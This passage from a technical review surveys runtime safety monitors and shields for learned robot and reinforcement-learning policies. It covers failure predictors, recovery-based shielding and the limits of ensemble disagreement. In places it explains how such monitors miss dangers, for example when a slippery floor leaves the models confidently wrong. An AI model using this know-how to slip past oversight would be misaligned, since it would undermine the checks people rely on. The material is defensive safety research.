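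The ensemble could still help decide when to call a person. Kenton and colleagues combined the mean and standard deviation of the five agents' value estimates into one alarm score. For agents trained on 10 levels, including the standard deviation improved predictions of a catastrophe at the next step. It helped less for predictions 10 steps ahead, and less again after training on 25 levels. The score therefore worked best for one-step warnings, which come too late for anyone to save an agent that is already in the air, one step from the lava.

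### Monitors for robots that plan several actions at once

Many recent robots learn by imitating demonstrations, and their policies output a short sequence of future actions, called a chunk, instead of one command at a time. The robot carries out part of the chunk and then plans again, so a monitor can check several actions before the robot takes any of them. The monitors described below mostly predict task failures, such as a missed grasp, because examples of these are easier to collect than examples of real catastrophes.

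Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025), in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, avoid the need for failures entirely. Their monitor, FIPER, trains on 50 successful runs per task in simulation, or 10 on a real robot. It computes two scores:

- The novelty of the camera image. A small network learns to copy the outputs of a fixed random network on images from the successful runs. On unfamiliar images the copy is poor, and the size of the mismatch is the score.
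- The indecision of the policy. The monitor samples many chunks for the same image and measures their entropy. A policy that wavers between two clear plans, such as passing an obstacle on the left or the right, scores lower than one whose chunks are scattered everywhere.

FIPER raises an alarm only when both scores stay high over a short period. It measures the spread of the planned actions but doesn't predict where they lead. Across five tasks, it caught 91% of failures, on average 30% of the way through the episode. It also flagged about a third of the successful runs, which gives a balanced accuracy of 0.78. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes not flagged, so guessing scores 0.5. An alarm from either score alone caught every failure but flagged 95% of successes.

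*Foresight* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses the content of the plan. A world model takes recent camera images and the planned chunk of actions and predicts the resulting latent states. A second network reads all the predictions made so far in the run and outputs a failure score. This network is trained with one label per run, success or failure, applied to every moment of the run. Nobody has to mark when each failure began, but the uneventful first minute of a failed run is also labeled as failure.

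Balanced accuracy was 0.94 on simulated tasks lasting about 250 steps, 0.80 on tasks of about 1,500 steps, and 0.78 on household tasks of about 8,600 steps, where the best competing monitor reached 0.64. These figures don't show how much time the robot would have had to react, because an alarm in the final second counts as much as an early one. Each check took 183 milliseconds on a powerful graphics processor, which is fast enough to run once per chunk but too slow for a robot that issues a new command every tenth of a second.

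Zhang and colleagues also tested whether the monitor works for a policy it wasn't trained on. They measured the area under the ROC curve, or AUC, which is the chance that a failed run scores higher than a successful one. A monitor trained on runs of a policy called π0.5 had an AUC of 0.94 on runs of another policy, ACT. A monitor trained on ACT had an AUC of only 0.56 on π0.5, barely better than chance. They think the likely reason is that π0.5 recovers from mistakes. Told to pick up a toy lion and then a banana, π0.5 may miss the lion, take the banana and go back for the lion. ACT may fail after missing the lion, so a monitor trained on ACT treats the miss as a failure. For the same reason, a monitor can become inaccurate when the policy it was trained on improves.

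*ContactGuard* (Zheng, Johnson-Roberson and Zhi, 2026) narrows the problem to the moment a robot's gripper closes. Half a second before a planned chunk of actions closes the gripper, the monitor rolls a world model forward one second under those actions and scores the predicted latent state half a second after closure. The check takes about 22 milliseconds. The world model learns from unlabelled recordings of robot movement, and only the scoring step, a linear classifier, needs labels, from about 250 grasps per task.

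In 50 live trials on each of four tasks, balanced accuracy ranged from 0.86 to 0.90. The monitor caught every failed grasp of a box but would also have aborted a quarter of the good ones. With a towel, it would have aborted only 4% of good grasps but missed 24% of failed ones.

*ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) checks both the current state and a predicted future state for signs of failure. A detector learns to score the current camera image, with a target that stays at 0 throughout a successful run and rises steadily from 0 to 1 over a failed one. A predictor then uses the detector's latent state and the planned actions to estimate, in one pass, the latent state up to 10 steps later. The same layer scores both latent states, and ReAP raises an alarm if either score is too high.

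ReAP's balanced accuracy averaged 0.80 over four combinations of policy and simulated benchmark. Its alarm came on average 40% of the way through a failed run, counting a missed failure as 100%. For two policies, Liu and colleagues also had a vision-language model estimate when each failure began. ReAP's alarms came before the estimated start by an average of 8% of the run for one policy (about 43 steps in a 535-step run) and 4.5% for the other. These averages exclude the failures that ReAP missed, about a fifth of the total for each policy.

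Liu and colleagues also tested FIPER on the same runs, and its alarms came after the estimated start of the failure, by 18% of the run for one policy and 49% for the other. The larger delay may be partly an artefact, because that policy outputs single, fixed actions and they had to construct the random samples that FIPER needs. Even so, the result shows that alarms can come early in an episode, on average, but after the failure has started.

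| Monitor | Input to the failure score | Outcomes used in training | Balanced accuracy | Timing of alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FIPER | Novelty of the image and spread of sampled plans | Successes only | 0.78 | 30% of the way through, for failures it caught |
| Foresight | Predicted latent states since the start of the run | One label per run | 0.78 to 0.94 | Ignored by the accuracy measures |
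| ContactGuard | Predicted latent state after the gripper closes | About 250 labelled grasps per task | 0.86 to 0.90 | Half a second before the gripper closes |
| ReAP | Current and predicted latent states | One label per run | 0.80 | 40% of the way through, with misses counted as 100% |

The tasks, policies and timing rules differ, so the table doesn't rank the monitors.

### Why the newer monitors predict the future after all

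Foresight, ContactGuard and ReAP combine direct failure prediction with the kind of dynamics model it was meant to replace. They forecast a future state, then score it using what they have learned about failure from outcomes. They score a predicted state because the current image often shows no sign of trouble. A gripper about to close slightly off-centre looks much like one about to succeed, and the difference lies in the planned movement.

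A network could in principle learn the link between the image, the plan and the outcome without an intermediate forecast. Zheng and colleagues tested this by training a classifier to predict the outcome directly from the current latent state and the planned actions. Its balanced accuracy was 0.74 to 0.78, compared with 0.86 to 0.90 for the version with a forecast, and more complex networks did no better overall. On the cup task, the direct classifier caught 17 of 25 failed grasps and ContactGuard caught 22. These counts are small, but the direct classifier had lower balanced accuracy on all four tasks.

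The amount of data probably explains much of it. With 250 labelled grasps, a direct classifier has to learn both how the gripper moves things and which results count as failures. The world model learns the movement from recordings that need no labels, so the 250 grasps are needed only for learning to tell good results from bad ones. The argument for direct prediction would be stronger for a fleet of robots with thousands of labelled failures.

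ReAP's experiments support direct prediction more strongly. Liu and colleagues scored different versions of the predictor on a scale that resembles balanced accuracy but gives less credit for later alarms. The predictor scored 0.49 when trained only to match the future latent state, 0.64 when trained only to predict the future risk, and 0.68 when trained to do both. Most of the benefit came from learning to predict risk, and learning to match the future state added a little more. The predictor also needed the planned actions, since it scored at most 0.54 when trained without them.

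The hybrids also keep the forecast short. ContactGuard simulates 30 steps and trains on its own multi-step forecasts, so it learns to limit accumulated error. ReAP forecasts in a single jump, so errors don't build up from step to step. When Liu and colleagues lengthened the jump from 10 steps to 20 or 30, the results got slightly worse.

However, a forecast still depends on familiar policies and tasks. ReAP lost some accuracy when it monitored a policy it hadn't trained on, although far less than Foresight lost in its worst case. On three unseen tasks, ReAP's balanced accuracy was 0.68, even after Liu and colleagues reset its alarm thresholds for those tasks.

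### Detecting a failure and preventing one

Most of these results measure how good the alarms are, not how much harm they prevent. The older work also tested acting on the predictions. Recovery RL handed control to another policy, both in simulation and on a physical robot, and counted the remaining violations. Lütjens and colleagues' controller chose different manoeuvres and had fewer simulated collisions. Kenton and colleagues' blocker stopped actions in the grid, but in their CoinRun experiments the alarm did not actually call anyone to intervene.

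The newer monitors have been tested less thoroughly. Römer and colleagues measured FIPER's alarms, and Zhang and colleagues scored Foresight on runs that had already finished. ReAP ran live on a real robot, but Liu and colleagues recorded its alarms without changing what the robot did, to compare every monitor on identical runs. ContactGuard came closest to intervening. When it raised an alarm, the robot paused for five seconds with its gripper open and then carried on, to show whether the grasp would have failed. This is a fair test of the decision to abort, but Zheng and colleagues leave recovering and completing the task to future work.

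Recording alarms without acting on them gives clean measurements, but the labels then describe only runs in which the policy stayed in control to the end. A working shield interrupts the policy and can put the robot in situations those runs never contained, such as standing half-turned at the top of the stairs after an emergency stop. The risk model has no outcomes from these situations to learn from. Recovery RL addresses this by continuing to train its critic on the combined behaviour of its task and recovery policies.

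Its protection still depends on whether the recovery policy can lower the risk from wherever it takes over. The critic's score can trigger the handover, but no separate check confirms that the robot can still stop.

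## The case for acting only while a fallback can still recover

A forecast that the robot will fall comes too late to help if the robot can no longer stop. Some shields therefore let the learned policy act only while a fallback policy could still bring the robot to a safe stop. Such a shield blocks an action unless it finds a safe recovery, rather than allowing the action because too few predicted futures are unsafe. This also leaves engineers less to verify, because they have to prove that the fallback is safe, not the learned policy, and the fallback can be as simple as braking.

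### Solving the game in advance

The strongest guarantees come from shields that engineers compute before the system runs. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) compute a shield from safety rules and an abstraction, a simplified model of what the surroundings might do after each action. The abstraction must include everything that can happen, but it doesn't need probabilities or exact equations.

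A computer then solves a safety game between the shield and the environment. On each turn, the environment can produce any observation the abstraction permits, and the shield picks an action. The winning region contains the states from which the shield can avoid a violation forever, whatever the environment does. At run time, the shield allows an action only if every state it could lead to is in that region.

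"Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding" gives the example of a tank that holds 100 litres. Between 1 and 2 litres flow in each second while the valve is open, and between 0 and 1 litre flows out each second whether it is open or closed. The valve must stay in each position for at least three seconds. Opening it could therefore add 6 litres before it can be closed again, with none flowing out, so the shield forbids opening it when the level is above 93 litres. The game used to compute the shield has only 602 states.

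Alshiekh and colleagues prove that, from the first step of training and for any policy, the rules are never broken and the shield blocks only actions that could lead to a violation. Both guarantees depend on the abstraction. If the real tank does something the abstraction rules out, the game counts as won, and the shield allows every action from then on. For the delivery robot, engineers might specify that the floor's grip never falls below 0.1. On floor polish with a grip of 0.05, the robot would need 2.3 metres to stop instead of 1.15, and the guarantees would no longer apply.

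### Why a small permitted risk is harder to guarantee

A classical shield blocks any action with even a tiny chance of catastrophe. If a robot's wheel can slip on any command, the shield may keep the robot away from stairs entirely. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (2018) suggests accepting small short-term risks, partly because the exploration they allow may reduce risk in the long run.

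The natural guarantee for such a shield is that the total probability of catastrophe stays below a limit. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) point out in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* that standard probabilistic shields don't provide this guarantee. These shields block an action if its risk exceeds that of the safest action by too much, but the risks of the allowed actions can still add up, as in the four-step example from Koenighofer and colleagues.

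Heck and colleagues also prove that no shield can keep the total risk within the limit without interfering with some policies that already meet it. Suppose a lift takes the robot to the north or the south landing with equal probability, and the limit on the risk of a fall is 50%. Each landing has a safe route and an unsafe route that always ends in a fall. A policy that takes the unsafe route on only one landing, whether north or south, has a total risk of 50%, which is within the limit. But a shield that leaves all such policies alone must allow the unsafe route on both landings, so it also allows a policy that always falls.

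Suppose the robot arrives on the north landing and proposes the deadly route. If the shield blocks that route, it interferes with a policy that was within the limit. If the shield allows it, the shield must block the deadly route on the south landing, which interferes with the other acceptable policy. The shield observes only the landing the robot reached, but whether the policy is within the limit depends on what it would have done on both. Heck and colleagues show that a similar example exists for every limit between 0 and 100%.

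They offer several compromises. An optimistic shield assumes the safest behaviour on the landing it can't observe. It never interferes with a safe policy, but it would allow the deadly route on both landings. A pessimistic shield assumes the most dangerous behaviour there and would block the route on both. A saturated shield fixes in advance which choices are allowed, for instance the deadly route only on the north landing, so that allowing any further policy would break the limit. To approximate such a shield, a computer starts from the classical one and adds recorded decisions one at a time, keeping each only if the riskiest policy the shield would then allow is still within the limit.

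In one simulated drone-delivery task, a greedy agent with no shield had a 24% risk of crashing, above the 20% limit. The classical shield removed the risk but allowed only 21% of the agent's choices. A standard probabilistic shield allowed every choice and left the risk at 24%. The shield built from recorded decisions allowed 66% of choices and reduced the risk to 20%. It was less suited to a cautious agent, blocking about one choice in seven even though that agent's risk was already 1.4%. All of this requires the true transition probabilities, which the delivery robot's engineers don't have.

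### Model predictive shielding

Solving a game for every state in advance becomes impractical as the number of state variables grows. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding* (Bastani, 2019) describes a method that checks only the robot's current state. The method needs a fallback policy and an invariant set, which is a set of safe states that the robot, once inside, never leaves while following the fallback. For the delivery robot, the set could contain every state in which it is standing still on the landing.

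At each step, the shield does the following:

1. It simulates the proposed action for one step.
2. From the resulting state, it simulates the fallback for up to N steps.
3. If the simulation reaches the invariant set without passing through an unsafe state, the state after step 1 is recoverable, and the shield allows the action.
4. If the simulation becomes unsafe, or N steps run out, the shield uses the fallback's action instead.

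A short induction proves that this keeps the robot safe. The robot starts in the invariant set, so its first state is recoverable. Suppose its state at time t is recoverable. If the proposed action passes the check, the next state is recoverable, because that is what the check tested. If the action fails, the fallback acts instead. Because the current state is recoverable, the fallback's path from it leads safely to the invariant set. The next state is on that path, so it is recoverable too. The robot therefore never enters an unsafe state, however bad the policy is.

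A horizon that is too short makes this shield more cautious without making it less safe. On wet tile, five steps were too few for a shield that simulates the learned policy to predict a fall from one metre away. Under Bastani's check, the robot has not stopped by the end of those five steps, so the shield blocks the action. The shield can also safely block the action if the computer runs out of time to finish the check.

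The fallback can use a complex policy to reach the invariant set. Bastani combines a recovery policy, trained by reinforcement learning to bring the system near a resting point, with a verified controller that holds it there. The recovery policy doesn't need to be verified because the shield simulates it each time before relying on it.

Bastani tested the method on a simulated cart that had to move to the right while balancing a pole. In runs of 200 steps, the learned policy was safe even without a shield, and the shield reduced its reward. In runs of 1,000 steps, longer than any in training, the unshielded policy was almost never safe, while the shielded one stayed safe throughout. A version without the recovery policy was equally safe but hardly moved, because it couldn't leave the invariant set. These results depend on known, deterministic dynamics.

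### Three futures to check

Approximate model-based shielding assumes that the policy stays in control after the proposed action. Some other shields assume that the safest possible actions follow. Model predictive shielding checks what happens if the fallback takes over after one step.

Suppose the delivery robot is driving at 1.5 metres per second on wet tile, straight towards the stairs, and its policy proposes holding that speed for another tenth of a second. Hard braking would stop the robot in 1.15 metres. Its fallback brakes half as hard, to protect the parcels, and needs 2.3 metres. The shield predicts four seconds ahead, which is long enough for the robot to stop with either kind of braking. The policy might never brake, or it might brake hard once the robot is 1.5 metres from the edge.

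| Distance to the edge | Reckless policy continues | Careful policy continues | Fallback takes over | Best possible response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.7 m | Falls, so block | Stops, so allow | Stops, so allow | Stops, so allow |
| 2.0 m | Falls, so block | Stops, so allow | Falls, so block | Stops, so allow |

The future under the best possible response is never riskier than the other two, so a shield that checks it allows the most commands. But this is safe only if the shield can carry out that response. If it approves the command at 2.0 metres because hard braking would prevent a fall, but later hands over to the gentle fallback, the robot falls.

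Simulating the policy has a similar weakness. At 2.0 metres, the shield would approve the careful policy's command because the policy is about to brake. If the policy then behaves differently from the simulation, the gentle fallback can't save the robot. Approximate model-based shielding hands control to a learned fallback policy without checking whether that policy can recover. A shield that checks the fallback's predicted trajectory tests the manoeuvre it would use, but it also blocks a careful policy that didn't need help.

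### A tube for every member of the ensemble

When the dynamics are unknown, the shield has to find a recovery that works despite the models' errors. *Reinforcement Learning with Ensemble Model Predictive Safety Certification* (Gronauer, Haider and colleagues, 2024) uses an ensemble for this. Its method searches for a recovery plan instead of testing one fixed fallback, so it comes close to checking the best possible response.

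The ensemble has five probabilistic networks. For a candidate plan, each network predicts a path and surrounds every point on it with an ellipsoid (a stretched ball) that represents where the real system might be. The ellipsoids along one path form a tube. At each step, the computer carries the previous ellipsoid forward through the network's dynamics and enlarges it by the network's predicted noise. Without feedback, the tube could soon become too wide to be useful, so the plan includes a rule that steers the system back towards the middle of the tube.

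The shield then solves

$$\min_{v_0,\dots,v_{N-1}}\lVert u-v_0\rVert^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathcal E_k^{(i)}\subseteq X\ \ (k=0,\dots,N),\qquad \mathcal E_N^{(i)}\subseteq X_{\text{term}},\qquad i=1,\dots,5$$

where u is the proposed action, v₀ to v_{N−1} are the planned actions, and 𝓔ₖ⁽ⁱ⁾ is network i's ellipsoid after k steps. X is the set of states that satisfy the safety constraints, and X_term is the terminal safe set, where the plan must end. In words, the shield changes the proposed action as little as possible, provided that all five tubes stay safe and finish somewhere safe. As under the worst-member rule, one dissenting network is enough to reject a plan.

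If the computer finds no new plan, the shield keeps following the one from the previous step, which leads to the terminal set. The induction is the same as Bastani's, except that a stored plan replaces the fixed fallback.

Gronauer and colleagues state four assumptions behind their claim of safety:

- A safe backup controller exists, which can keep the system within a small safe set.
- The system starts inside that safe set, and the terminal set lies inside it too.
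- Random disturbances are bounded, and small changes in the state or action have limited effects.
- The real path stays inside the tubes, or at least between them.

They acknowledge that the last assumption is very strong. The formula for the tube adds only one standard deviation of predicted noise at each step, so the tube's size alone doesn't ensure that the real path stays inside it.

Before training, the backup controller collects 8,000 samples, which takes less than three minutes at 50 commands a second. The controller can be poor at the task as long as it is safe. This method needs only safe data, unlike Recovery RL and similar methods, which need recordings of violations. The terminal set begins as the region of starting states. It later grows to the smallest convex region around the states in which the shield found a plan, with a delay so that the agent can't exploit new errors in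 the models. Because this region is convex, it can include states the system has never visited.

The tests covered four simulated tasks, with five training runs each. Gronauer and colleagues also tried adding to each network's predictions a rough physical model whose parameters were off by 20%.

| Task | State variables | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | No violations with the rough model | Well below the best comparison method, but much better with the rough model |
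| Cart and pole | 4 | Hard to keep safe, because the pole is unstable from the start | Close to the best |
| Two-joint arm | 8 | No plan found in up to 39% of steps in the worst run | Well below the best, slightly better with the rough model |
| Drone | 12 | Almost no violations with the rough model; without it, one comparison method did about as well | Close to the best, slightly better with the rough model |

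Without the rough model, the ensemble still had some violations, but generally far fewer than the five comparison methods. Adding the rough model reduced them by about another factor of ten. That is encouraging for a delivery robot, since its engineers could easily write down braking equations that are off by 20%.

In additional pendulum experiments, larger ensembles had fewer violations, as expected when any member can veto an action. Longer horizons led to faster learning but more violations. A longer horizon gives the system more time to return, so the shield lets it move further from familiar states. It also gives the models' errors more steps in which to grow. Designers therefore can't make this shield safer just by lengthening the horizon, though that might work for a shield that counts predicted falls.

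Computation is another obstacle. To keep the optimisation manageable, Gronauer and colleagues used at most 20 neurons per hidden layer and constrained no more than two state variables. They left running the method on a real robot to future work.

### A lower bound from Gaussian processes

A Gaussian process can represent lack of knowledge without an ensemble. It is a single model that predicts the next state by comparing the current state and action with recorded ones. Its prediction is a bell curve, which is narrow near the recorded data and wider farther from it.

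Goodall and Belardinelli (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models*, use such a model in a version of Bastani's check. The shield simulates the policy's action and then a linear fallback controller. At each step it calculates an ellipsoid that should contain the real state with probability 1 − ε_t. It allows the action if every ellipsoid is safe and the last one lies inside the invariant set. If the chance of losing recoverability at step t is at most ε_t, the chances add up to

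$$\Pr(\text{safe for all } T \text{ steps})\ \ge\ 1-\sum_{t=0}^{T}\varepsilon_t$$

With a tolerance of 0.0001 per step, for example, a run of 200 steps is safe with probability at least 98%. The paper lists a tolerance ten times smaller for its experiments, but the bounds it reports match a tolerance of 0.0001.

The shield calculates the ellipsoids directly from the model, so a stricter tolerance requires no extra computation. A shield that used random rollouts would need about 46,000 without a single failure to show with 99% confidence that the risk is below 0.0001. For 0.00001 it would need about 460,000, whereas approximate model-based shielding uses 512.

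The real bound may be looser than the stated one, because each ellipsoid covers only one step and the fallback has to stay safe throughout the recovery. Goodall and Belardinelli use the same tolerance for each ellipsoid however long the recovery is. Over 100 steps, the chance of leaving at least one ellipsoid could therefore be up to 100 times that tolerance.

The proof also assumes that the model's uncertainty is well calibrated, that the predicted distributions are close to bell curves, and that engineers already have a linear fallback and its invariant set. The last assumption is hard to reconcile with unknown dynamics, because calculating an invariant set normally requires a model of the system, at least near its resting point.

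Goodall and Belardinelli tested the shield on ten simulated tasks. The table shows the reward at the end of training for four of them, with the probability of staying safe in brackets. Bastani's method used the true dynamics and ran without noise or disturbances. The penalty method is PPO-Lagrangian, a standard algorithm that needs no shield or fallback.

| Task | Gaussian-process shield | Bastani's method | Penalty method |
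|---|---|---|---|
| Cart and pole at a target speed | 30.7 (100%) | 43.2 (100%) | 171.0 (81%) |
| Car on a hill | 91.3 (100%) | 85.1 (100%) | 73.2 (88%) |
| Navigation around an obstacle | 22.9 (100%) | −1.8 (100%) | 34.2 (0%) |
| One-legged hopping robot | 1,000 (100%) | 1,000 (100%) | 624 (0%) |

The Gaussian-process shield was perfectly safe on all ten tasks by the end of training, but violations occurred earlier, before the model was well calibrated. A robot training beside a stairwell could fall during that early period.

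The hopping robot's perfect score is also less impressive than it looks. The invariant set was too small for any proposed hop to count as recoverable, so the shield overrode the policy at every step, and the robot earned its reward of 1,000 for staying upright. Goodall and Belardinelli conclude that the method's usefulness depends critically on the fallback and the size of its verified safe region. In the conclusion to *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models*, they add that the calculations become demanding above about 20 state variables, and that obstacles whose movement is unknown, such as a person stepping onto the landing, remain an open problem.

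### Learning the fallback

*RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) removes the need for a ready-made fallback by training two policies at once. One pursues the task, and the other minimises the probability of ever breaking a safety rule. This probability counts a violation equally whether it comes in two steps or 200, unlike the discounted score in Recovery RL.

RECREG allows an action if the probability of a violation, with the fallback in control afterwards, is below that step's share of the total risk budget. As training improves the fallback, it approaches the safest possible policy. Checking what would happen under the fallback then becomes the same as checking the best possible response, and the shield can carry out the response it has checked. When the shield rejects an action, the task policy learns to give that action a value of zero, which discourages it from proposing the action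 again.

The method has three modes. One uses the true transition probabilities, one estimates them by counting transitions, and one learns the risk directly without a model. Only the mode with true probabilities gives a guarantee from the start of training. For the counting mode, the number of visits needed to every action in every state grows in proportion to

$$\left(\frac{H^*}{\varepsilon'}\right)^2|S|\,\log\frac{|A||S|}{\delta}$$

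where H* is the number of steps within which unsafe actions reveal themselves, ε′ is the permitted model error, |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, and δ is the permitted chance that the guarantee fails. For a small grid with 100 squares, four actions, H* = 16, ε′ = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, this comes to about 2 billion visits each, before any constant factor. Worse, "every action in every state" includes driving off the landing. The robot would have to fall many times before the guarantee against falling took effect.

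In small simulated environments, the modes that learn from experience needed far less data than this in practice. Over ten training runs, they met the required safety level in almost every environment, and most of the shortfalls were in the larger environments. With known probabilities, RECREG also earned more reward than ProbShield, an existing method with formal guarantees, in all four environments tested. In a grid game with bombs, for example, RECREG earned a reward of 26.3 and was safe in 99.7% of episodes, compared with 19.0 and 98.5% for ProbShield.

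Goodall and Belardinelli also built a version on DreamerV3 for the Atari game Seaquest, where a submarine rescues divers. One rule required the submarine to surface within 30 steps of picking up a diver. The shield simulates the proposed action and then the learned fallback inside the world model, so it differs from approximate model-based shielding mainly in which future it checks. The agent earned more reward with this shield than with that method and had a low rate of violations. The guarantees carry over only if the world model is accurate enough, and the experiments didn't show that it was.

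### What survives when the dynamics are learned

Bastani's induction fails if the model is wrong about the recovery. Suppose the robot is 1.4 metres from the edge on fresh floor polish, its fallback is hard braking, and the models predict that it can stop in 1.15 metres. Holding its speed for one more step would leave 1.25 metres, so the shield allows it. The robot actually needs 2.3 metres. Even if the shield detects the error a tenth of a second later, braking will not stop the robot before the edge. An ensemble helps if at least one member predicts the longer slide, and a Gaussian process helps if the polish makes the recorded state look unfamiliar. If the sensors register nothing unusual about the floor, both methods may miss the danger.

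A guarantee based on physical limits still holds as long as the limits are right. If the engineers calculate braking distance for a grip of 0.05 instead of 0.1, the robot is safe on the polish without having to predict how slippery it is, but it must slow down earlier on every floor.

The approach also gives a learned model an easier task than simulating the policy, because the model only has to predict a short, standard manoeuvre, not everything a changing policy might do. Engineers can measure that manoeuvre directly by making the robot brake hard on every floor of the building, well away from the stairs. They don't need a learned model to know that a robot standing still on a level landing won't fall. I think this is the best argument for the approach, but it depends on the machine having a safe resting state it can reach quickly.

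An aeroplane in flight has no such state, and the one-legged robot's safe region was too small to be useful. When no fallback is known, engineers can train one, as RECREG does, but it can't protect the robot until it has learned to recover. They could train it first in a simulator or on a taped outline of the stairwell. The robot's safety on the real landing would then depend on how closely the simulator or outline matched it.

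## Do the models disagree when they are wrong?

The worst-member rule, UNISafe, Dyna-SAuR and the five tubes of Gronauer and colleagues all use an ensemble to reveal where a learned model doesn't match the real landing. They depend on the members making different predictions when they are wrong, so they can't detect a mistake that all the members make.

### What agreement can prove

Disagreement between ensemble members should help identify unreliable predictions. Training pulls every member towards the recorded outcomes, so their predictions are similar where data are dense. Where data are sparse, training constrains the predictions little, so members that started with different weights give different answers. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for detecting unfamiliar situations, notes that members often disagree more where training data are sparse or the dynamics have shifted, but it treats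 disagreement as a proxy for epistemic uncertainty and not as a complete alarm.

Disagreement is only one part of the error. For B members with predictions μ_b, an average prediction μ̄ and a true outcome y,

$$\frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B}(\mu_b-y)^2=(\bar\mu-y)^2+\frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B}(\mu_b-\bar\mu)^2$$

The left side is the members' average squared error. The last term is their disagreement, and the term before it is the squared error of their average prediction, which disagreement doesn't measure. Large disagreement therefore proves that some members are wrong, but members can also agree and all be wrong. Suppose five members predict that the delivery robot will roll 14.8, 14.9, 15.0, 15.1 and 15.2 centimetres, but it slides 25. The average squared error is 100.02 square centimetres, of which disagreement accounts for 0.02.

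### A new floor that looks like the old one

Disagreement works as an alarm only if the ensemble members diverge on unfamiliar inputs and a new situation produces unfamiliar inputs. Khan and Šiljak (2026) point out in *Nothing to Disagree About* that the second assumption usually goes unstated. In statistics, covariate shift is a change in the inputs, and concept shift is a change in what follows from the same inputs. A robot in a room it has never visited receives new inputs, whereas a robot on invisible floor polish may receive the same inputs as before even though its commands have different results.

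Suppose the robot has driven only on dry carpet, where each braking command reduces its speed by 0.49 metres per second. Its five models use its position, speed and command to predict the next state. On polish with a grip of 0.05, they predict that the first braking command will slow the robot from 1.5 to 1.01 metres per second, but it slows only to 1.45. The carpet data also covers braking at 1.45 metres per second, so all five models then predict a drop to 0.96. The models agree on the same mistake at every step until the robot goes over the edge.

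Adding the previous speed and command to the inputs could help, because the carpet data contains nothing like a robot that brakes and barely slows. The ensemble members might then disagree, if they had learned to use the extra inputs. Changed dynamics can also produce unfamiliar inputs later, such as when the robot starts to skid sideways, but by then it may be too late to avoid an unsafe state. *Out-of-Distribution Dynamics Detection* (2021) compares each prediction with what happens next, so it can detect changed dynamics only after the robot has taken the step.

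### How a small error grows

A shield that simulates many steps also has to deal with errors that build on one another. Let d_k be the distance between the predicted and real states after k steps. Let e be the largest error the model makes in one step from a correct state, and let L be the most by which a step can multiply an existing error. Then

$$d_{k+1}\le L\,d_k+e$$

To see why, consider the state the model would have predicted if it had started from the robot's true state. The actual prediction is at most L·d_k away from that state, and the robot's real next state is at most e away from it. The rollout starts from the true state, so d₀ = 0. The error is then at most e after one step, e(1 + L) after two and e(1 + L + L²) after three. After H steps,

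$$d_H\le e\left(1+L+\dots+L^{H-1}\right)=e\,\frac{L^H-1}{L-1}$$

When L = 1, the sum is eH. *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Asadi, Misra and Littman, 2018) proves a version for random dynamics, where the distances are between distributions of states. It also shows that L can be the smaller of the model's growth factor and the real system's.

With an error of 1 centimetre per step and 15 steps, the rollout length in approximate model-based shielding, the bound gives:

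| Growth factor L | Largest error after 15 steps |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.08 m |
| 1 | 0.15 m |
| 1.1 | 0.32 m |
| 1.2 | 0.72 m |

When L is 0.9, old errors fade and the total error never exceeds 10 centimetres. When L is 1.2, the predicted position from a model accurate to a centimetre can be off by 72 centimetres after a second and a half, almost a third of the distance the robot travels in that time.

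The bound is exact for some deterministic linear systems, but the real error is often much smaller. *Understanding Rollout Error in Graph World Models* (Song and Cai, 2026) derives the same kind of bound for models of networks, such as a set of software agents and their tools. In tests on seven kinds of network, the one with the largest estimated growth factor, about 225, had the smallest median error after 32 steps.

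Differences between members grow as errors do, but they start smaller if the members share most of their error. Suppose every member makes the same 1-centimetre error at each step, plus its own constant error of about a millimetre. In a linear system with L = 1.2, the shared error reaches 72 centimetres after 15 steps, while the members' own errors separate them by about 7 centimetres.

### A block on a slippery floor

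Khan and Šiljak measured how well disagreement tracks physical error in a simulated task where a round pusher moves a T-shaped block. They used DINO-WM, a world model built on a pretrained image encoder that stays fixed. A predictor takes the features of the last three camera frames, along with the pusher's position, velocity and actions, and predicts the features of the next frame. It has to infer the block's position and speed from the images because it receives no direct measurement of either.

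They trained three of these predictors and measured disagreement by the spread of the three predictions. An error in image features doesn't show how far the block is from its predicted position, so they trained another small network, called a probe, to read the block's position from the features. The physical error is the distance between the position the probe reads from the prediction and the block's true position in the simulator.

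When the models predicted one step ahead under the conditions they had trained on, their disagreement had a rank correlation of 0.56 with physical error, across 9,400 predictions. A rank correlation is 1 if more disagreement always goes with a larger error, and 0 if there is no consistent relation. When the models continued from their own output, as they would in a shield's rollout, the correlation fell to 0.22 by step 15. Pooling the steps of a rollout would hide this decline, because disagreement and error both tend to increase with time. The step number alone ranked the pooled errors just as well as disagreement did.

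Khan and Šiljak then changed the simulated world partway through a rollout and compared the result with an otherwise identical rollout without the change. They ran 200 such pairs for each change. The predictors looked only one step ahead and kept receiving real camera frames, which could show the change. If they had predicted the whole rollout from a single frame taken before the change, their predictions would have been the same with or without it.

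| Change | Physical error | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Slippery floor, on which the block keeps sliding | × 2.79 | × 0.77 |
| More friction between pusher and block | × 1.45 | × 1.07 |
| Sudden shove, at the step where it happens | × 11.2 | × 1.00 |
| Different lighting, with the same physics | × 1.04 | × 1.13 |

The slippery floor nearly tripled the physical error, but disagreement fell by almost a quarter. An alarm set to go off in 5% of unchanged rollouts went off in only 2% of those with a slippery floor. No model could have predicted the shove, but disagreement was also below normal two steps later, when the displaced block was visible in the input. The harmless lighting change caused the largest rise in disagreement. The small rise in physical error in that row comes from probe errors on the relit images.

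The slippery-floor result is the most convincing of these. Disagreement normally rises when the block moves more, and the block moved almost twice as far on the slippery floor, so disagreement should have risen. When Khan and Šiljak compared only steps with similar amounts of movement, disagreement was 14% to 45% lower on the slippery floor. The lighting result is weaker because, in a smaller check with 30 rollouts, the response to lighting was indistinguishable from the response to friction.

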